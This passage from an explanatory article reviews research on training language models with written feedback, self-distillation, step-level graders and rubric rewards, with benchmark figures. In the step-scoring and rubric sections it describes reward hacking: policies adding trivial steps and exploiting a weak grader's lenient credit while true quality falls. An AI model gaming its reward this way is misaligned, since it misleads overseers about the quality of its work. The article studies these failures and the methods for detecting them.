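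Other methods change the model's weights. Ye and Benton cite Scheurer and colleagues (2022), who had a model use written feedback to improve its answers and then trained it on the improved answers. These serve as demonstrations, but because the model wrote them, they are probably closer to its usual output than an expert's answers would be.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train on the original answers, including the bad ones. Their model learns to write the kind of answer that would receive a particular comment. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $p(c \mid x, y)$ the probability that a judge then makes comment $c$. The target is

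$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

Suppose the starting model gives a correct, concise answer 10% of the time, a correct but rambling one 30% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. The judge comments "correct and concise" on 80%, 10% and 5% of these answers, respectively. A model that reproduces the answers that received this comment is right 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the starting model. Most of its remaining mistakes are ones the judge missed.

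To approximate this, Luo and colleagues put the judge's comment before the question and trained the model to produce the answer that had received it. A second stage repeats this with new answers and comments. When the model is used, it is given a favourable comment before the question. The model clearly learned what the comments meant, since it scored 68.5% on one mathematics benchmark after a fully positive comment and 17.1% after a fully negative one.

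Luo and colleagues compared training on written comments with GRPO, which trains on scores, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-5-nano supplied both the comments and the scores in a single response. Comments worked about as well as the best use of scores. The average over five mathematics benchmarks was 38.7% with comments and 38.4% with scores. On general reasoning, comments gave 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for GRPO after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers and 43.9% for GRPO alone.

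Despite the paper's title, the researchers still used numbers. They used a correctness check to choose one right and one wrong answer per problem for the first stage, and the judge's scores to find the favourable comments. Verbal feedback seemed to reduce over-optimisation, since GRPO pushed the judge's scores higher without becoming more accurate. But when the judge praised short answers, the model wrote even shorter ones, and training became unstable until the researchers removed comments about length.

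### A model that teaches itself

On-policy distillation grades every token the student writes, but it requires a stronger teacher. Self-distillation uses the same model as both student and teacher, and the teacher has an advantage because it sees feedback on the student's answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes the aim as training a model to do without feedback what it can do with feedback.

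Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a simple example. A user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B writes one that includes n. The feedback is that n should be left out. The researchers then show the model the question and the feedback, and measure how likely it now finds each token of its original answer. The update for the token $y_t$ depends on

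$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $f$ is the feedback. If the feedback lowers the probability of the token that causes the mistake from 0.9 to 0.09, then $A_t$ is −2.3. A token whose probability doesn't change gets 0. Ordinary GRPO would give every token in the answer the same negative value. In practice, the method also compares the probabilities of about 100 alternatives at each position.

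Hübotter and colleagues tested this on 131 programming contest problems, using error messages and failed tests as feedback, which can carry far more information than the single bit in a pass or fail. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts, and grading each attempt a second time added little computation. SFT on the teacher's successful answers, which is close to Scheurer and colleagues' approach, reached 42.7% but required twice as many generated answers. Half of the tests used for the final scores were also used during training, so all these scores may be somewhat high.

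The researchers then averaged the token values into one number per attempt, which removed the detailed credit assignment but kept the influence of the feedback. This still beat GRPO, though by less than the full method did, so the content of the feedback and its application to single tokens each helped. But the feedback was not all in words, because it could include a correct solution that the model had found in another attempt. After 60 steps, the model reached 39.9% with only error messages and test results, 42.6% with only a correct solution, and 48.3% with both.

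Correct solutions are useful even when the environment returns only a score. Hübotter and colleagues ran self-distillation and GRPO for five hours each on the same hardware, using science questions and tool use tasks. Self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. About two-thirds of that difference came from one model's chemistry results, and GRPO did better in three of the ten comparisons.

The method depends on the model's ability to understand its mistakes. It beat GRPO by a wide margin with the bigger Qwen3 models but only slightly with the smallest, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older series. The teacher can also deteriorate along with the student. Without measures to keep the teacher stable, training eventually broke down, and the best score was only 36.1%.

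Feedback doesn't always help stronger models either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested self-distillation with a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing code for graphics processors. The average score was 26.3% when the teacher was given the results of running the code and 30.4% when it was not. Scores varied much more between runs than between the two versions, so feedback may not have hurt, but there is no sign that it helped. The paper suggests that feedback may be redundant where the reward is already finely graded or the model is strong enough to recognise its errors without it.

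Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks such as playing a character or imitating a student's mistakes, many of which call for subjective judgement. A language model gave each answer a score and a critique, the policy wrote a second answer after seeing the critique, and the GRPO update used both answers. Across ten tasks, the average score was 0.533 before training, 0.678 after GRPO with scores alone and 0.726 with critiques as well. Adding critiques raised the score on eight tasks and lowered it on two. Writing a second answer takes extra computation, which could explain part of the gain.

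A model can also write its own critique. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the model reads its finished attempt and the outcome, briefly notes what went wrong, and uses the notes to grade each token of the attempt. Liu and colleagues report better results than distillation from a 72-billion-parameter teacher, with 3.8 times less computation than GRPO. They say this turns a constant amount of information per attempt into an amount that grows with the attempt's length. But the outcome is the only new information the model receives about the attempt. The rest of the notes come from its own understanding of the task, so the feedback is more detailed but not necessarily more accurate.

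### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only its result. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) credit Lightman and colleagues (2023) with showing that this works better than checking outcomes alone. Labels for the steps are hard to get, though. Human labels are reliable but expensive. The usual automatic method has a model continue from each step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. For a solution with 20 steps and 16 continuations per step, that takes 320 continuations. These labels can also be wrong, because a step with an arithmetic mistake looks fine if the model usually corrects it later.

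Training a policy on step scores creates other opportunities for reward hacking. If each approved step earns a point, for example, the policy can collect more points by adding trivial steps. Averaging the scores removes that incentive, but then one fatal error barely lowers the score of a solution with many easy steps.

Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, trains a model to check solutions without using step labels. The model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as valid or not, and predicts whether the final result is correct. The reward depends only on that prediction. Since checking the steps helps the model predict the result, rewarding good predictions should also improve the checking. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there is none.

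| Grader | Training labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | none | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | none | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ImplicitPRM | 3,200 outcomes | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | human step labels | 56.5 |

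The grader trained on human labels started from an older model, so its lower score is weak evidence about the value of those labels. ImplicitPRM is a fairer comparison because it started from the same model as TIPS and used the same number of labels. It also learns step scores from outcomes, but it doesn't write out any reasoning. It scored 51 points lower than TIPS, and even the untrained model did much better when it could reason first. This is close to the comparison missing from Ye and Benton's experiment, and it suggests that their score-only grader failed at least partly because it couldn't reason before marking, although mathematics may differ from fiction here.

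Fan and colleagues also show when outcome labels should teach a model to check steps. Let $Z$ be the grader's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ what the model has already worked out before it starts writing. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the reasoning contains about the steps. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of a pass-or-fail event with probability $P_e$, the grader's error rate. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step label is known.

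If the outcome is initially a coin toss, the grader errs 10% of the time and the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. In mathematics, the remaining uncertainty is small because valid steps usually lead to a correct answer. But an agent can take sensible steps and still fail, or make a mistake and still succeed. If the step labels leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

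The results for agents are weaker. On a benchmark of agents' records, TIPS raised the Thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%, so the grader still missed the first error about half the time on the kind of task where step-by-step feedback would be most useful. These scores measure how well graders find mistakes, and a policy trained against such a grader might learn to exploit the mistakes the grader misses.

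### Scoring each criterion

Rubrics can also supply the reward directly. Gunjal and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, for tasks without a simple automatic check. Each prompt comes with its own criteria, such as "mentions the risk of bleeding", and a language model decides whether an answer meets each one. If $s_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

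$$R(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x, y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This form comes from *Rubric Dropout* (2026). The grader answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one, but the policy still receives a single number.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. They kept the rubrics and training settings the same and changed only the grader, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B, which costs considerably more to run, as the strong one. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met but that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

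| Grader and subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 15–21% throughout |
| Strong, science | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. In most of its mistakes, the grader gave credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

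A better grader could not fix flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with the strong grader, three judge models using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

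Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, which gave about 90% of the weight to criteria that an answer could meet by including something and less than 9% to avoiding faults. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but can't easily list every way an answer could be misleading or long-winded. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the panel, though a stronger judge, can still be wrong. The experiment also didn't include a policy trained on one overall score, so it doesn't show that rubrics are worse than a single number.

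One remedy, *Rubric Dropout*, ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy never optimises quite the same rubric twice. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a grader and records when the policy starts to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They compared the probability the policy assigned to good rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its prompt, and the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

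### What if the critic cannot judge the task?

Detailed feedback can make up for a model's weakness if the critic has reliable information. Hübotter and colleagues selected programming problems so hard that the starting model solved fewer than 3% of them in 64 attempts. A model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward until its first success, but this one could learn from error messages when it failed, because the program that ran its code could always report what had happened. With self-distillation, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as with repeated sampling.

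Even an imperfect critic can help. Luo and colleagues compared comments in the style of a professional reviewer with vaguer ones in the style of an ordinary user. The average mathematics score with the vaguer comments was only 2.5 points lower than with the professional ones, and still 5.8 points above the starting model's. Haiku's unimproved grader was much weaker than the expert, yet it recovered 39% of the possible gain. By Ye and Benton's formula, a poor grader can help as long as its judgements tend to agree with true quality.

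Feedback in words doesn't help if the critic is wrong about which plans are better, and more detailed feedback may teach the policy the wrong lesson faster. Scoring steps or criteria only divides the critic's judgement into parts. This may help an expert who would otherwise overlook something, but not one who misunderstands the problem.

Models that help people find faults could make the critic more capable, but that is a different improvement from using words instead of numbers.
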